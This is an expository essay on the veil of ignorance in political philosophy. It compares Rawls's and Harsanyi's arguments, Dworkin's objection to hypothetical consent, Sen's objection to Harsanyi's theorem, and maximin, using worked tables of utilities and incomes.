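# The veil of ignorance as a way of choosing principles, and the objection that it is not neutral

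## What the veil of ignorance is and what has to be specified

The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment in moral and political philosophy in which a person chooses rules for a group without knowing which member of the group they will turn out to be. The American philosopher John Rawls named the device and made it famous in 1971, in a book that argued for equal basic liberties and for protecting the worst off. The economist John Harsanyi had used much the same device in the 1950s to argue for the highest possible average welfare. Both arguments start from a chooser who does not know who they will be, so their different conclusions have to come from something other than the ignorance.

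Dividing a cake among several people illustrates the basic idea. If the person who cuts the cake also picks first, they have every reason to cut one large slice and take it. *Distributive Justice*, a set of university course notes on Rawls, gives the usual remedy, which is to let everyone else pick first. The cutter gets whatever is left and so has a reason to cut evenly.

Now suppose the slices are assigned by lot. This is closer to a veil of ignorance, because the cutter does not know which slice they will get. But if the cake is cut into six slices, the average slice is one sixth of the cake, however uneven the cuts. A cutter who cares only about the average amount of cake they can expect therefore has no reason to cut evenly. A cutter does have a reason if they want to avoid getting a thin slice, or if later mouthfuls are worth less to them than the first. Ignorance alone does not produce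 equal slices, because the result also depends on how the slices are assigned and on the cutter's attitude to risk.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) imagines people choosing together the principles that will govern their society's main institutions, including its constitution and economy. None of them knows their class, their talents or even what they value in life, so "no one is able to design principles to favor his particular condition". Rawls calls the whole choice situation the original position, and the veil is one part of it. The choosers still look after their own interests, but they cannot tell which principles would serve those interests at other people's expense.

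Rawls wanted the veil of ignorance to keep out knowledge that people have in older social contract theories, such as John Locke's. Locke imagined free and equal people agreeing to set up a government, but they know everything about themselves, including their sex and their property. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Locke thought that most of them could rationally give up their political rights in return for the benefits of political society, which left a small class of propertied men with the vote. Rawls traced the problem to the starting point, where the rich know that they are rich and can hold out for better terms.

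The idea of judging impartially is much older than the name "veil of ignorance". In 1739, David Hume tried to explain how people who mostly attend to their own affairs manage to agree in their moral judgements. He answered that they imagine the view of a "judicious spectator" who considers everyone's interests. Adam Smith's "impartial spectator" and Kant's categorical imperative are later versions of the same standpoint, but they serve to justify moral rules, whereas Hume mainly wanted to explain moral judgements. Setting one's own interests aside takes effort, and a person can fail at it without noticing. The economist William Vickrey replaced that effort with ignorance. In a 1945 passage quoted in Mongin (2001), *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, someone picks an economy to join with "an equal chance of landing in the shoes of each member of it". Vickrey's single informal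 paragraph turned a question about impartiality into one about choice under risk, for which a theory already existed.

### The six settings

The chooser is the person behind the veil, and the designer is the person who sets it up. The designer has to settle six things before the veil can be used.

1. What does the chooser not know? Legal Theory Blog's *Legal Theory Lexicon* (2026) takes the case of someone choosing the rule for who pays the lawyers in a civil suit. The designer can hide whether the chooser will be plaintiff or defendant. A rule that makes losing defendants pay both sides' lawyers, and never makes losing plaintiffs do so, then looks less attractive. The designer can go on to hide whether the chooser is rich or poor, and a rule under which each side buys the best lawyer it can afford comes under pressure too.

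2. What does the chooser still know? Rawls's choosers know economics, psychology and the other sciences in general terms. They know that resources are moderately scarce and that people's aims conflict. Without some such knowledge they could not tell what any principle would lead to.

3. Whom might the chooser turn out to be, and with what probability? A society contains farmers, but also dairy farmers and wheat farmers, and Rawls concedes that no manageable theory can take up every such standpoint, so that the choice of positions "becomes part of the theory of justice". The odds need a decision as well. Vickrey gave no reason for making them equal. Harsanyi gave a short one, which Mongin splits into a step from impartiality to ignorance and another from ignorance to equal chances, and he finds neither step logically compelling.

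4. How does the chooser compare one life with another? To say that one person's gain outweighs another's loss, the chooser needs a common scale on which to measure both. A chooser who looks only at the worst-off position needs less, since it is enough to identify that position and then to tell which arrangement improves it.

5. How does the chooser treat risk? This is a separate matter from the odds. A chooser may give every position the same chance and still refuse to rank gambles by their average result. Mongin complains that critics on Rawls's side do not always keep the two apart.

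6. Which options are on the table? Rawls's choosers do not invent principles. They receive a list drawn from the history of political philosophy, compare the entries two at a time and agree on the one that survives. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position*, noted in 1973 that Rawls himself had no doubt that a much longer list would contain a better theory than his own.

### Thin and thick veils

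Veils differ most visibly in how much they hide. A thin veil, such as Harsanyi's, hides only the chooser's identity. The chooser knows everyone's desires and circumstances but not which of these people they are. A thick veil, such as Rawls's, also hides what people value, the history and wealth of their society, and the odds of occupying each position.

Versions of the veil also differ in whether choosers keep their own tastes. Vickrey's chooser does not know which income they will receive but keeps their own tastes, and so judges a stranger's income by what they themselves would make of it. From 1955 Harsanyi required the chooser to imagine having the other person's tastes as well as their income. Mongin thinks this is the better model of impartiality, because a moral judge should give their own tastes no more weight than anybody else's. It is also much harder to do, because the chooser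 must guess how a labourer's wage feels to someone who wants different things from life, rather than just how they themselves would live on it.

Rawls hides people's desires from the chooser, even though a chooser who wants to do well by everybody would seem to need them, because existing institutions have already shaped what people want and the principles are meant to judge those institutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a segregated society whose members have grown up with racial prejudice. Behind a thin veil, the chooser gives their prejudiced preferences the same consideration as any others, and may approve laws that cater to them. A defender of the thin veil could exclude the prejudiced preferences first, but then somebody has to decide which preferences those are.

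Behind a thick veil, a chooser does not know what anyone wants, and so cannot say which principle satisfies people best. Rawls fills this gap with what he calls primary goods (rights, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect), which he thinks anyone needs whatever their aims. Critics such as Michael Sandel and Alasdair MacIntyre doubted that a person so stripped of purposes could choose principles rationally at all. The usual reply is that people can know a good deal about what they will need without knowing what they will need it for. Personal safety, for example, is useful to both a monk and a stockbroker. That seems right for safety but is less obvious for income, since the monk may not want more of it.

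### One table, three rules

In economics, a utility is a number that stands for how good an outcome is for a particular person, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities it might bring, each weighted by its probability. For example, an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5. An aggregation rule turns many people's utilities, rankings or judgements into one decision.

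Three people, Ana, Ben and Cleo, have to choose one of three policies. The first three columns of numbers give each person's utility under each policy. In this example, utilities are comparable between people, so a 6 for Ben is as good for him as a 6 is for Cleo.

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 14 | 6 | 1 | 21 | 84 | 1 |
| Q | 9 | 6 | 4 | 19 | 216 | 4 |
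| R | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | 5 |

Without a veil, Ana wants P and Cleo wants R. Ben is indifferent between P and Q and prefers both to R. Their choice will depend on who can hold out longest or shout loudest.

A chooser behind a thin veil can see the whole table and has one chance in three of being each person. If the chooser maximises expected utility, they pick P, which is worth (14 + 6 + 1) / 3 = 7, compared with about 6.3 for Q and 5 for R. This is the same as picking the highest sum, because when the number of people is fixed, the highest sum is also the highest average.

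A more cautious chooser might use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcomes are 1, 4 and 5, so this chooser picks R. Rawls describes maximin as choosing as if an enemy were going to assign one's place, which is roughly the position of the cake-cutter who picks last.

The remaining rule comes from the theory of bargaining. It starts from a fallback, which is what each person gets if there is no agreement. A person's gain is their utility minus their fallback, and the Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, is everyone's gains multiplied together. The Nash rule picks the option with the largest product. With a fallback of zero for everyone, the products are 84, 216 and 125, so Q wins. One very small gain can keep the product low. Cleo's gain is 1 under P and 4 under Q, so multiplying by it leaves P's product unchanged but quadruples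 Q's. Somebody also has to specify the fallback, and a different one can change which option wins.

The Nash rule can apply behind a veil, even though the chooser has nobody to bargain with, because the option with the largest product of utilities also has the largest average logarithm of utility. A chooser who has an equal chance of being each person, and who counts each doubling of utility as the same improvement, whether from 1 to 2 or from 7 to 14, will therefore pick Q.

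The same table therefore gives three defensible answers, although the chooser is ignorant of exactly the same thing in each case. The veil stops Ana from favouring P because she is Ana, and it rules out any rule that names her. It doesn't determine whether to add the figures, multiply them or look only at the lowest. That depends on the setting for risk and on whatever reasons the designer can give for it. The list of options also matters. If R is removed, the maximin chooser switches to Q, which the Nash rule also selects.

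Rawls divides his theory into an account of the choice situation and a set of principles that he argues people would agree to there. He acknowledges that a reader may accept either part and reject the other.

### Hypothetical consent

Suppose the three adopt R because a cautious chooser behind the veil would have picked it. Ana complains that she gets 5 under R when she would have gotten 14 under P. One might reply that she would have agreed to R if asked before she knew who she was.

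Dworkin argued that a hypothetical agreement does not by itself give a reason to hold people to its terms, because it is "no contract at all". If Ana had really signed an agreement, her signature would be a reason to hold her to it, even if she had misjudged the deal, but she signed nothing. In one of Dworkin's examples, the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday, when he did not know its value. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have accepted that price on Monday.

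Hypothetical consent sometimes matters. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may reasonably ask whether he would agree to a transfusion. Dworkin allows this because the man's will, at that moment and in those circumstances, already favours the treatment. Ana, by contrast, would want R only if she were a different chooser, with less knowledge.

Dworkin distinguishes a person's antecedent interest from their actual interest. Taking a bet at good odds is in a gambler's antecedent interest, while backing the horse that wins is in their actual interest. R may be in the antecedent interest of a cautious person who could be anyone, but that does not make it fair to impose R on Ana, who is like a gambler holding the winning ticket. Even if she would gladly have sold the ticket before the race for twice what she paid, it would be unfair to take it from her at that price when her horse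 is about to win.

The veil of ignorance needs a defence beyond the claim that it screens out unfair proposals. People can reject a plainly unfair proposal for being unfair, without a veil. When a proposal is not plainly unfair, the veil changes what it is prudent for the chooser to want, and a defence of the veil has to justify that change.

The reply is to concede that a hypothetical agreement binds no one. Rawls answers, in a passage Dworkin quotes, that the conditions built into the original position are ones "that we do in fact accept", or could come to accept on reflection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the device helps people work out what their own convictions about justice commit them to, and gives them no new duty. In Dworkin's poker example, the players find halfway through a hand that the deck is a card short. One proposes throwing the hand in, and another,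 who is about to win, refuses. Telling him that he would have agreed to this before the game does not bind him, but it does point out that only someone holding his cards could object.

On this reading, we tell Ana that being Ana is no reason for a rule that pays her 14, and we don't claim that she promised anything. The veil is a way of seeing which rules still look good without that reason. Ana may accept that her identity should not count but deny that the chooser should be so cautious, in which case she can still support P. Dworkin ends up near this view, because he treats the original position as a halfway point in a deeper theory, which has to argue for the conditions of the choice.

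I think the reply succeeds, but it makes the result depend on premises that people can refuse.

Some critics say the original position leaves out convictions that matter to justice, such as a concern for other people's good. Robert Nozick held that people have property rights before they enter any society, so principles of justice should not be chosen in ignorance of who owns what. The original position gives someone who believes this no reason to accept R, P or Q.

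## Harsanyi's case for maximising average utility

Utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the most welfare, no matter who has it. For a long time they gave little reason for adding welfare up rather than combining it in some other way. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad tendencies of an act over everyone it affects, but he gave no reason for summing in particular, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Economists had meanwhile lost confidence in adding up welfare, and Harsanyi opened his 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, with their doubts about measuring it and comparing it between people. Abram Bergson had proposed that everyone should instead pick whatever formula for social welfare suited their own value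 judgements. Harsanyi thought that a rational and impartial person has much less freedom to choose a formula.

Harsanyi's argument starts from what makes a preference moral. Ana prefers P because it gives her 14, which is not a moral reason. She forms a moral preference when she asks which policy she would choose if she had a one-in-three chance of being each of Ana, Ben and Cleo. Harsanyi called this the "equiprobability model" of value judgements. It first appeared in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (Harsanyi, 1953), where the argument takes up only a few lines. Mongin and Pivato explain in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* (2018) that Harsanyi built the argument on a theory of choice under risk that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

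### Utilities from lotteries

Von Neumann and Morgenstern begin with a person's ranking of lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give four conditions that the ranking has to meet:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person ranks at least one as high as the other.
- Transitivity: if they rank X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, they rank X at least as high as Z.
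- Independence: if they prefer X to Y, they still prefer X after someone mixes the same chance of Z into both.
- Continuity: if they prefer X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of X and Z is worse than Y.

Anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if they were maximising expected utility, and we can work out their utilities from their choices. Suppose we want Ana's utility for Q. She likes P best and R least, so we can set her utility for P at 1 and for R at 0. We then offer her a choice between Q for certain and a lottery between P and R, and adjust the odds until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens when the chance of P is 4/9, her utility for Q is 4/9.

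Ana's utilities in the original table were 14, 9 and 5. These give the same information on another scale, because 9 is four ninths of the way from 5 to 14. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but changing them doesn't alter the ratios of the gaps between utilities.

### The impartial observer theorem

Harsanyi's own presentations of the theorem were informal. The derivation below follows the version in Greaves, which makes the premises explicit.

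1. List everything the observer might turn out to be. Each possibility is a pair of a person and a policy, such as being Ana under P or being Cleo under R, so three people and three policies make nine pairs. Being Cleo includes having Cleo's tastes and character.

2. Treat each policy as a lottery over these pairs. Choosing P means accepting one chance in three of being each person under P. This is the equal-chance assumption, which Rawls rejects.

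3. Assume that the observer's ranking of all such lotteries meets the four conditions. The observer then has a utility for each of the nine pairs, and ranks the policies by the average of the three utilities that each might bring. Some critics deny that a rational observer has to choose in this way.

4. Assume that when a lottery can only land on Ana, the observer ranks it exactly as Ana would. Greaves calls this the principle of acceptance. An observer who dislikes Ana's way of life must still prefer being Ana under P to being Ana under Q, because Ana does.

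5. Compare the observer's utilities for being Ana with Ana's own. Both sets of numbers represent the same ranking of the same lotteries, so they can differ only in their zero and their unit. The observer's utility for being Ana under a policy is therefore *a* times Ana's own utility plus *b*, where *a* is positive and neither number depends on the policy. The same goes for Ben and Cleo, each with their own *a* and *b*.

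6. Put these expressions into the average from step 3. The *b*s add the same amount to every policy and make no difference to the ranking. That leaves an average of the three people's utilities, each multiplied by its own *a*. If we now express everyone's utility in the observer's units, the multipliers disappear:

W = (1/n) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

W is the value of the policy, n is the number of people, and u₁ to uₙ are their utilities.

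The three people's utilities in the table were already comparable, so W is the same average as before: 7 for P, about 6.33 for Q and 5 for R. The observer therefore chooses P.

The principle of acceptance supplies much of the moral content of Harsanyi's argument, since it distinguishes his observer from Vickrey's. Yet Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find nothing like it in the 1953 paper and only a footnote about it in 1955. Harsanyi did not state it precisely until 1977.

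The ranking also depends on the multipliers in step 6, which express how the observer compares one person's life with another's, for example being Ana under P with being Cleo under Q. Suppose the observer thinks a unit on Ana's scale is worth only half a unit on Ben's or Cleo's. The averages become 4.67 for P, 4.83 for Q and 4.17 for R, so Q ranks highest, and every premise of the theorem still holds. This is why Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

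Harsanyi did not see the need for such comparisons as a serious obstacle. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) imagines deciding which friend to give a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. He would surely consider, among other things, who would enjoy it most. He could be wrong about that, but he denies that the risk of error makes the comparison meaningless. The example supports comparing how much close friends would enjoy a concert, but a theorem about a whole society needs comparisons between strangers, and two careful observers may not agree on them.

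Once the observer has a common scale, they care only about average utility, so how utility is spread between people makes no difference. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, gives a two-person case in which the observer must be indifferent between both people having a utility of 2 and one having 4 while the other has 0.

A hundred dollars usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so moving it from rich to poor usually raises average utility. Harsanyi's observer can therefore favour a good deal of equality in income, but only because of what the income does for people.

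### Average and total

The 1/n in the formula is the observer's chance of being any given person, which is why the theorem gives an average. Harsanyi notes that total utility gives the same ranking when the number of people is fixed.

If the population is fixed, it also doesn't matter whether the observer averages over people first or over chances first. Suppose a coin toss will decide between P and R. Ana's expected utility is 9.5, Ben's is 5.5 and Cleo's is 3, which average 6. Averaging over people first gives 7 and 5 for the two policies, and averaging those over the coin toss also gives 6.

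Average and total utility can rank policies differently when a policy changes how many people there are. Suppose a fourth policy gives six people a utility of 5 each. Its total is 30, above P's 21, but its average is only 5. An observer who is certain to be one of the people who exist prefers P, while someone who wants the largest total prefers the fourth policy. The observer's preference depends on who is in the lottery, which the theorem takes as given.

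### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's 1955 paper also contains an argument that uses no veil. Its premises are that each person's ranking of lotteries meets the four conditions, that society's ranking meets them too, and that society respects unanimity (the Pareto principle). This means that if everyone ranks one lottery at least as high as another, so does society, and if someone also prefers it, society prefers it. The aggregation theorem shows that society then ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of people's utilities, with a positive weight for each person. The premises don't make the weights equal, so Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, according to which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare.

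Another of Nebel's cases illustrates why the premises support adding up people's utilities. Two people can have a utility of 3 each for certain, or they can toss a coin that gives one of them 8 and the other 0. Each expects 4 from the coin toss, so both prefer it, and the Pareto principle requires society to prefer it too. Suppose that society cares about inequality and gives the worse-off person's utility a weight of 3/4 and the better-off person's a weight of 1/4. The safe option then has a value of 3, and the coin toss has a value of 2 whichever way it lands. A society that maximises expected value must therefore prefer the safe option, which violates the Pareto principle.

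Many opponents of utilitarianism reply by rejecting one of the premises. Some say that society may overrule a unanimous preference for a gamble when everyone knows beforehand that it will leave somebody with nothing. That seems reasonable if inequality is bad in itself, though it means denying two people the option they both want. Others keep the Pareto principle and deny that society should rank lotteries by expected value.

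Completeness is a demanding condition as well, since people often can't say which of two policies they would rather have. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) represent an undecided person by a set of utility functions. The person ranks one lottery at least as high as another only if every function in the set does. They add a new unanimity condition, which is that society must not rank one lottery at least as high as another if nobody does. Provided that everyone firmly agrees about at least one pair of outcomes, whichever function we pick from each person's set, some weighted sum of those functions must be among the functions that society uses. Weighted sums therefore still apply when people are undecided about a good deal, although society may end up undecided too.

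### Whether the sum is a sum of welfare

The numbers added up in both theorems come from choices between lotteries. Utilitarians want to add up welfare, which is how well people's lives go. The economist Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that Harsanyi had not shown these to be the same quantity, and John Weymark later developed the objection. If a person's utility is higher under P than under Q, the person is better off under P, so the two scales put P and Q in the same order. But the size of the gap between P and Q may differ on the two scales, and a sum depends on the size of those gaps.

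Suppose that the table of P, Q and R gives each person's welfare, and that all three people are cautious, in that each maximises the expected square root of their welfare when faced with a lottery. Ana would then prefer a certain welfare of 9 to an even chance of 18 or nothing, because the square root of 9 is 3 and half the square root of 18 is about 2.1. She meets all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Her utilities, in their sense, are the square roots of her welfare, and the observer has to average these utilities.

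| Policy | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Cleo's utility | Average utility | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.74 | 2.45 | 1.00 | 2.40 | 7.00 |
| Q | 3.00 | 2.45 | 2.00 | 2.48 | 6.33 |
| R | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 5.00 |

The observer picks Q, although P contains more welfare. Every premise of the theorem is true in this example, but the conclusion is not utilitarian. It is closer to prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off.

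Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen that the theorem needs a further premise before it supports utilitarianism. They still think it is important because it links the right attitude to inequality with the right attitude to risk. If people should be neutral about risks to their own welfare, the theorem supports utilitarianism, and if they should be cautious, it supports giving priority to the worse off.

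Harsanyi dismissed the objection in a 1977 reply that Greaves quotes. He said that Sen would have us choose policies by a weighted sum of these utilities and then refuse to call them welfare, which he called a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks he missed the point, and the reply does fail as a defence of utilitarianism. It has more force for someone who only has to choose a policy, because once we grant the premises and the square roots, the theorem implies that we should choose Q, whatever we call the numbers. The remaining dispute is whether choosing Q gives up some welfare for Cleo's sake.

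Kenneth Arrow and Rawls both made the related complaint that the numbers only express people's attitudes to gambling and have no moral significance. Harsanyi points out that differences in utility have a definite meaning in behaviour. If Ana's utilities for P, Q and R are 14, 9 and 5, she prefers a coin toss between P and R to having Q for certain, because the step up from Q to P is larger than the step down from Q to R. This shows that such differences are meaningful, but it doesn't answer Sen, because Ana might make the same choice if the steps were equal in welfare and she enjoyed a gamble.

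The philosopher John Broome calls the missing premise Bernoulli's hypothesis. It holds that one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when it has the higher expected welfare. That would rule out the square roots and turn Harsanyi's sum into a sum of welfare. Broome finds the hypothesis implausible at first sight. It would mean that someone with a good life should be indifferent between keeping it and tossing a coin that would either double its welfare or reduce it to zero.

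Gustafsson and Kowalczyk offer some indirect support. The aggregation theorem and the principle of impartiality together imply that everyone's utility depends on their welfare in the same way, so the same attitude to risk must be right for everyone. Neutrality is arguably the natural choice, because it favours neither caution nor risk-taking, but one could equally conclude that everyone should be somewhat cautious. Most people would probably find that easier to accept than the coin toss.

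Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, by denying that Sen's question had a definite answer. She compares welfare to the size of boxes. Everyone can tell which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side, twice the area of a face or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. She suggests that talk of welfare was similar before decision theory. People could say which life was better, but "twice as large an improvement" had no single meaning. On this view, Harsanyi was free to give it one without proving that his scale matched the true scale of welfare, because no such scale existed.

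Greaves's argument still allows some scales to be better than others. If we measured pleasure by the level of some hormone, we would have no reason to expect equal changes in the hormone to matter equally to the person. A scale built from lotteries at least starts from judgements about which prospects are better for someone. Greaves presents her conclusion about the meaning of welfare as tentative, and she does not solve the problem of weights.

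This is the best of the replies, but it succeeds only if nothing else already determines the size of the gaps. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe several other ways to measure them, most of which rely on awkward assumptions. Health economists, for instance, ask how many years in poor health are worth one year in good health, which assumes that each extra year in the same state is worth as much as the last.

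The least restrictive method is to ask people to rank exchanges. Without thinking about lotteries, Ana may be able to say that swapping R for Q would improve her life exactly as much as swapping Q for P. That puts Q halfway from R to P, whereas the scale based on her choices between lotteries puts it four ninths of the way. If judgements like this are reliable, "twice as large an improvement" has a meaning that doesn't depend on lotteries, and Sen can reasonably ask whether Harsanyi's numbers fit it.

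Some economists still think that utilities don't measure welfare. In *Welfare vs. Utility*, Dietrich (2022) argues that natural assumptions lead to a different measure, which captures how strongly people's welfare changes and requires only evidence about which options they choose or report as better. He says that Harsanyi's theorem is among the results that change when this measure replaces utility.

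## Rawls's case for protecting the worst off

Harsanyi's observer accepts any loss to one person if the gains to others outweigh it. Rawls thought this made utilitarianism a weak basis for a constitutional democracy, because a citizen could lose basic rights if others gained enough as a result. He wanted principles that secure those rights first and deal with economic inequality afterwards, and he used the original position to argue for them.

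### The choosers and their task

Each chooser in the original position represents a citizen, much as a trustee looks after a beneficiary. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (2001) describes these citizens as free and equal because they all have two "moral powers" to at least the degree that social cooperation requires. These are the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form, revise and pursue an idea of a good life. Each chooser tries to secure the conditions in which their citizen can use both.

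The choosers are mutually disinterested, which means that each tries to get the best outcome for the citizen they represent and has no direct concern for how other citizens fare. The citizens need not be selfish. If they care most about their children or their church, the choosers who represent them will protect those concerns.

Rawls leaves benevolence out of the choosers' motives because a trustee who doesn't know whom they represent has to consider every position anyway. He also leaves out envy and any special dread of risk. Making the choosers benevolent might seem fairer, but the designer would then have to decide how benevolent they should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers whether they should care half as much about other people's good as about their own, or a fifth as much, and finds no clear answer.

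The choosers pick principles for what Rawls calls the basic structure of society: its constitution, its system of property and markets, and the family. These institutions shape people's prospects and ambitions from birth. The choice is final, and everyone will know which principles govern them. The choosers work from a list that includes average and total utilitarianism, perfectionism (which directs society towards human excellence), views that weigh several principles case by case, and Rawls's own two principles.

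### Why the veil is thick

Rawls's veil hides each citizen's class, talents, aims, race, sex and religion from those choosing the principles. They do know that people will keep disagreeing about religion and morality.

A thin veil would be enough to stop anyone from holding out for better terms, since it also leaves the choosers with nothing to tell them apart. Rawls hides desires as well because unjust institutions may have shaped them, as with the prejudices in the segregated society described earlier. This can be a problem even when the desires involve no malice. Women who grew up without the vote may not miss it, and a chooser who looked only at their desires would give little weight to their lack of it.

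Harsanyi later excluded "antisocial" preferences such as malice and envy from the calculation. Rawls replies that a utilitarian has to explain why some satisfactions count for nothing, and he suspects that an unstated ideal or theory of rights lies behind the exclusion. This is a fair challenge, although Rawls also relies on an ideal, that of free and equal citizens, which he builds openly into the choice situation.

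### The two principles

Rawls revised the wording of his principles several times. In the later version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, they amount to the following:

1. Each person has an equal right to a fully adequate scheme of equal basic liberties.
2. Social and economic inequalities must satisfy two conditions. They must attach to positions that are open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and they must be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society. The second condition is the difference principle.

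The basic liberties include freedom of conscience, speech and association, the right to vote and hold office, the integrity of the person, and the protections of the rule of law. They also include a right to personal property, but not a right to own factories or other means of production. Rawls leaves each country to decide whether those should be privately or socially owned.

The first principle takes priority over the second, and fair equality of opportunity takes priority over the difference principle. A society therefore may not give up a basic liberty, even to raise everyone's income. It may limit one liberty only to protect the basic liberties as a whole. For example, rules of order at a meeting limit when people may speak so that everyone can be heard.

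The priority of liberty applies only where a society can establish the liberties effectively. Rawls later added that meeting basic needs takes priority even over the first principle, at least to the extent necessary for people to understand and use their rights.

### Who counts as worst off

In the earlier example, the maximin chooser picked R by comparing utilities. Rawls compares people's shares of primary goods instead, so "maximise the lowest utility" is a simplification of his view. Suppose P, Q and R all secure the same liberties and opportunities, and the utilities in the example come from the following incomes, in thousands of dollars.

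| Policy | Ana's income | Ben's income | Cleo's income | Lowest income | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 45 | 36 | 36 | 1 |
| Q | 50 | 45 | 40 | 40 | 4 |
| R | 30 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 5 |

Cleo has expensive tastes and needs $50,000 to be as satisfied as Ana and Ben are with $30,000. R equalises satisfaction by giving her the largest income, whereas the difference principle selects Q because its lowest income is higher than that of any other option. If Q also banned Ana's religion, the first principle would rule it out before anyone compared incomes, and P would be selected instead.

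The example simplifies Rawls in other ways. The difference principle applies to institutions rather than to a single division of money, and it compares what people in different social positions can expect over a whole life.

Rawls avoids utilities partly because people's ultimate aims conflict and he thinks there is no measure of their fulfilment that everyone could accept. He instead compares people's shares of primary goods, such as rights and income, which others can check. He later redefined primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens, rather than what anyone would want. This lets him answer the objection that a monk may not want more income, since primary goods no longer depend on what people want. It also ties them to an ideal of citizenship, which is one reason critics say they are not neutral.

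### Maximin and the basic liberties

Rawls illustrates maximin with three decisions whose results depend on circumstances the chooser can't control. The table below shows his figures in dollars, with an added column for the average if the three circumstances are equally likely.

| Decision | First circumstance | Second circumstance | Third circumstance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −700 | 800 | 1,200 | 433 |
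| 2 | −800 | 700 | 1,400 | 433 |
| 3 | −500 | 600 | 800 | 300 |

Maximin selects the third decision. It gives up an average of $133 in order to reduce the largest possible loss from $700 to $500. Rawls agrees that maximin is usually a poor guide to choices under uncertainty. He thinks it becomes reasonable when three conditions hold:

- The chooser has no reliable way to estimate the probabilities.
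- The chooser cares little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

The choosers in the original position lack reliable probabilities because the veil hides their society's culture and history. They know that conditions there make democracy possible, but not whether its people want a democracy or whether the citizen they represent belongs to a religious majority or minority.

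The second condition holds if life is good enough for the least advantaged people in a society that follows the two principles. They have the same basic liberties as everyone else, fair opportunities and a reasonable income, and Rawls argues that such a society would be highly satisfactory. The third condition holds because the principle of average utility could allow a society to restrict some people's liberties to benefit others.

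Utilitarians reply that in the real world slavery or persecution would almost never maximise total welfare. Rawls answers that he doesn't need such extreme cases, since a large majority might gain a good deal from limiting the religious freedom of a small and weak minority. A trustee who accepted a principle allowing this, hoping that their citizen was in the majority, would not be taking the citizen's religion seriously, because believers don't regard their faith as something to stake on a chance of more money. Rawls admits that he reaches an impasse with anyone who holds that a rational person would trade any interest for enough of another.

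Harsanyi argued that maximin is irrational as a general rule for decisions, but Rawls says he never proposed it as one. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls puts little weight on the missing probabilities and relies mainly on the second and third conditions. This makes the argument easier to defend, because a cautious person may refuse to gamble with their freedom even when they roughly know the odds.

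Another objection is that the argument is really utilitarian. Suppose that everyone's utility rises steeply until they have secure liberties and an adequate income, and then levels off. Choosers who maximised average utility would then adopt the two principles as well. Rawls accepts that one can describe his choosers as maximising a utility function of this shape, but one could describe almost any theory of justice mathematically in this way. His function represents what free and equal citizens need, whatever actual citizens prefer, so he has built the ideal of citizenship into it from the start.

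The maximin argument strongly supports equal liberties when the alternative is maximizing average utility with no guarantees. It does little to support the difference principle, since a chooser could avoid intolerable outcomes by choosing equal liberties and a decent minimum income.

### Keeping the agreement

Rawls's other arguments depend on what it would be like to live under the principles. The first concerns what he calls the strains of commitment. People who make an agreement in good faith must have reason to believe they can keep it, even if they turn out to be among the worst off. They can't accept a gamble while planning to back out if they lose. Rawls doubts that anyone could sincerely promise to accept a lifelong loss of liberty so that others could have more of what they want.

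Some critics say the original position involves no real agreement, because choosers with the same information and aims are in effect one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people can agree without bargaining, as when two people exchange commitments by marrying. That seems right, although the argument may not need several choosers, since one person who had to promise to live by the principles would also have to consider whether they could keep the promise.

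Rawls also requires the principles to be public, because free and equal citizens should know the principles that govern them. This rules out secrecy of the kind considered by the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought that society might be happier if only an enlightened few knew that morality was based on the principle of utility. The choosers must therefore consider how people would feel if they knew that others' greater gains were the official reason for their own poor prospects. Rawls thinks that many would lose confidence in their own worth. Equal liberties, by contrast, support people's self-respect by giving everyone the same public status as a citizen.

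A utilitarian can answer that self-respect is already part of utility, so the principle of utility will recommend equal liberties if they support self-respect. Rawls replies that if average utility is highest when people publicly follow his two principles, the choosers should adopt those principles, rather than the principle of utility, as their public standard. The utilitarian can still say that utility makes that standard correct, but Rawls is looking for the public standard itself.

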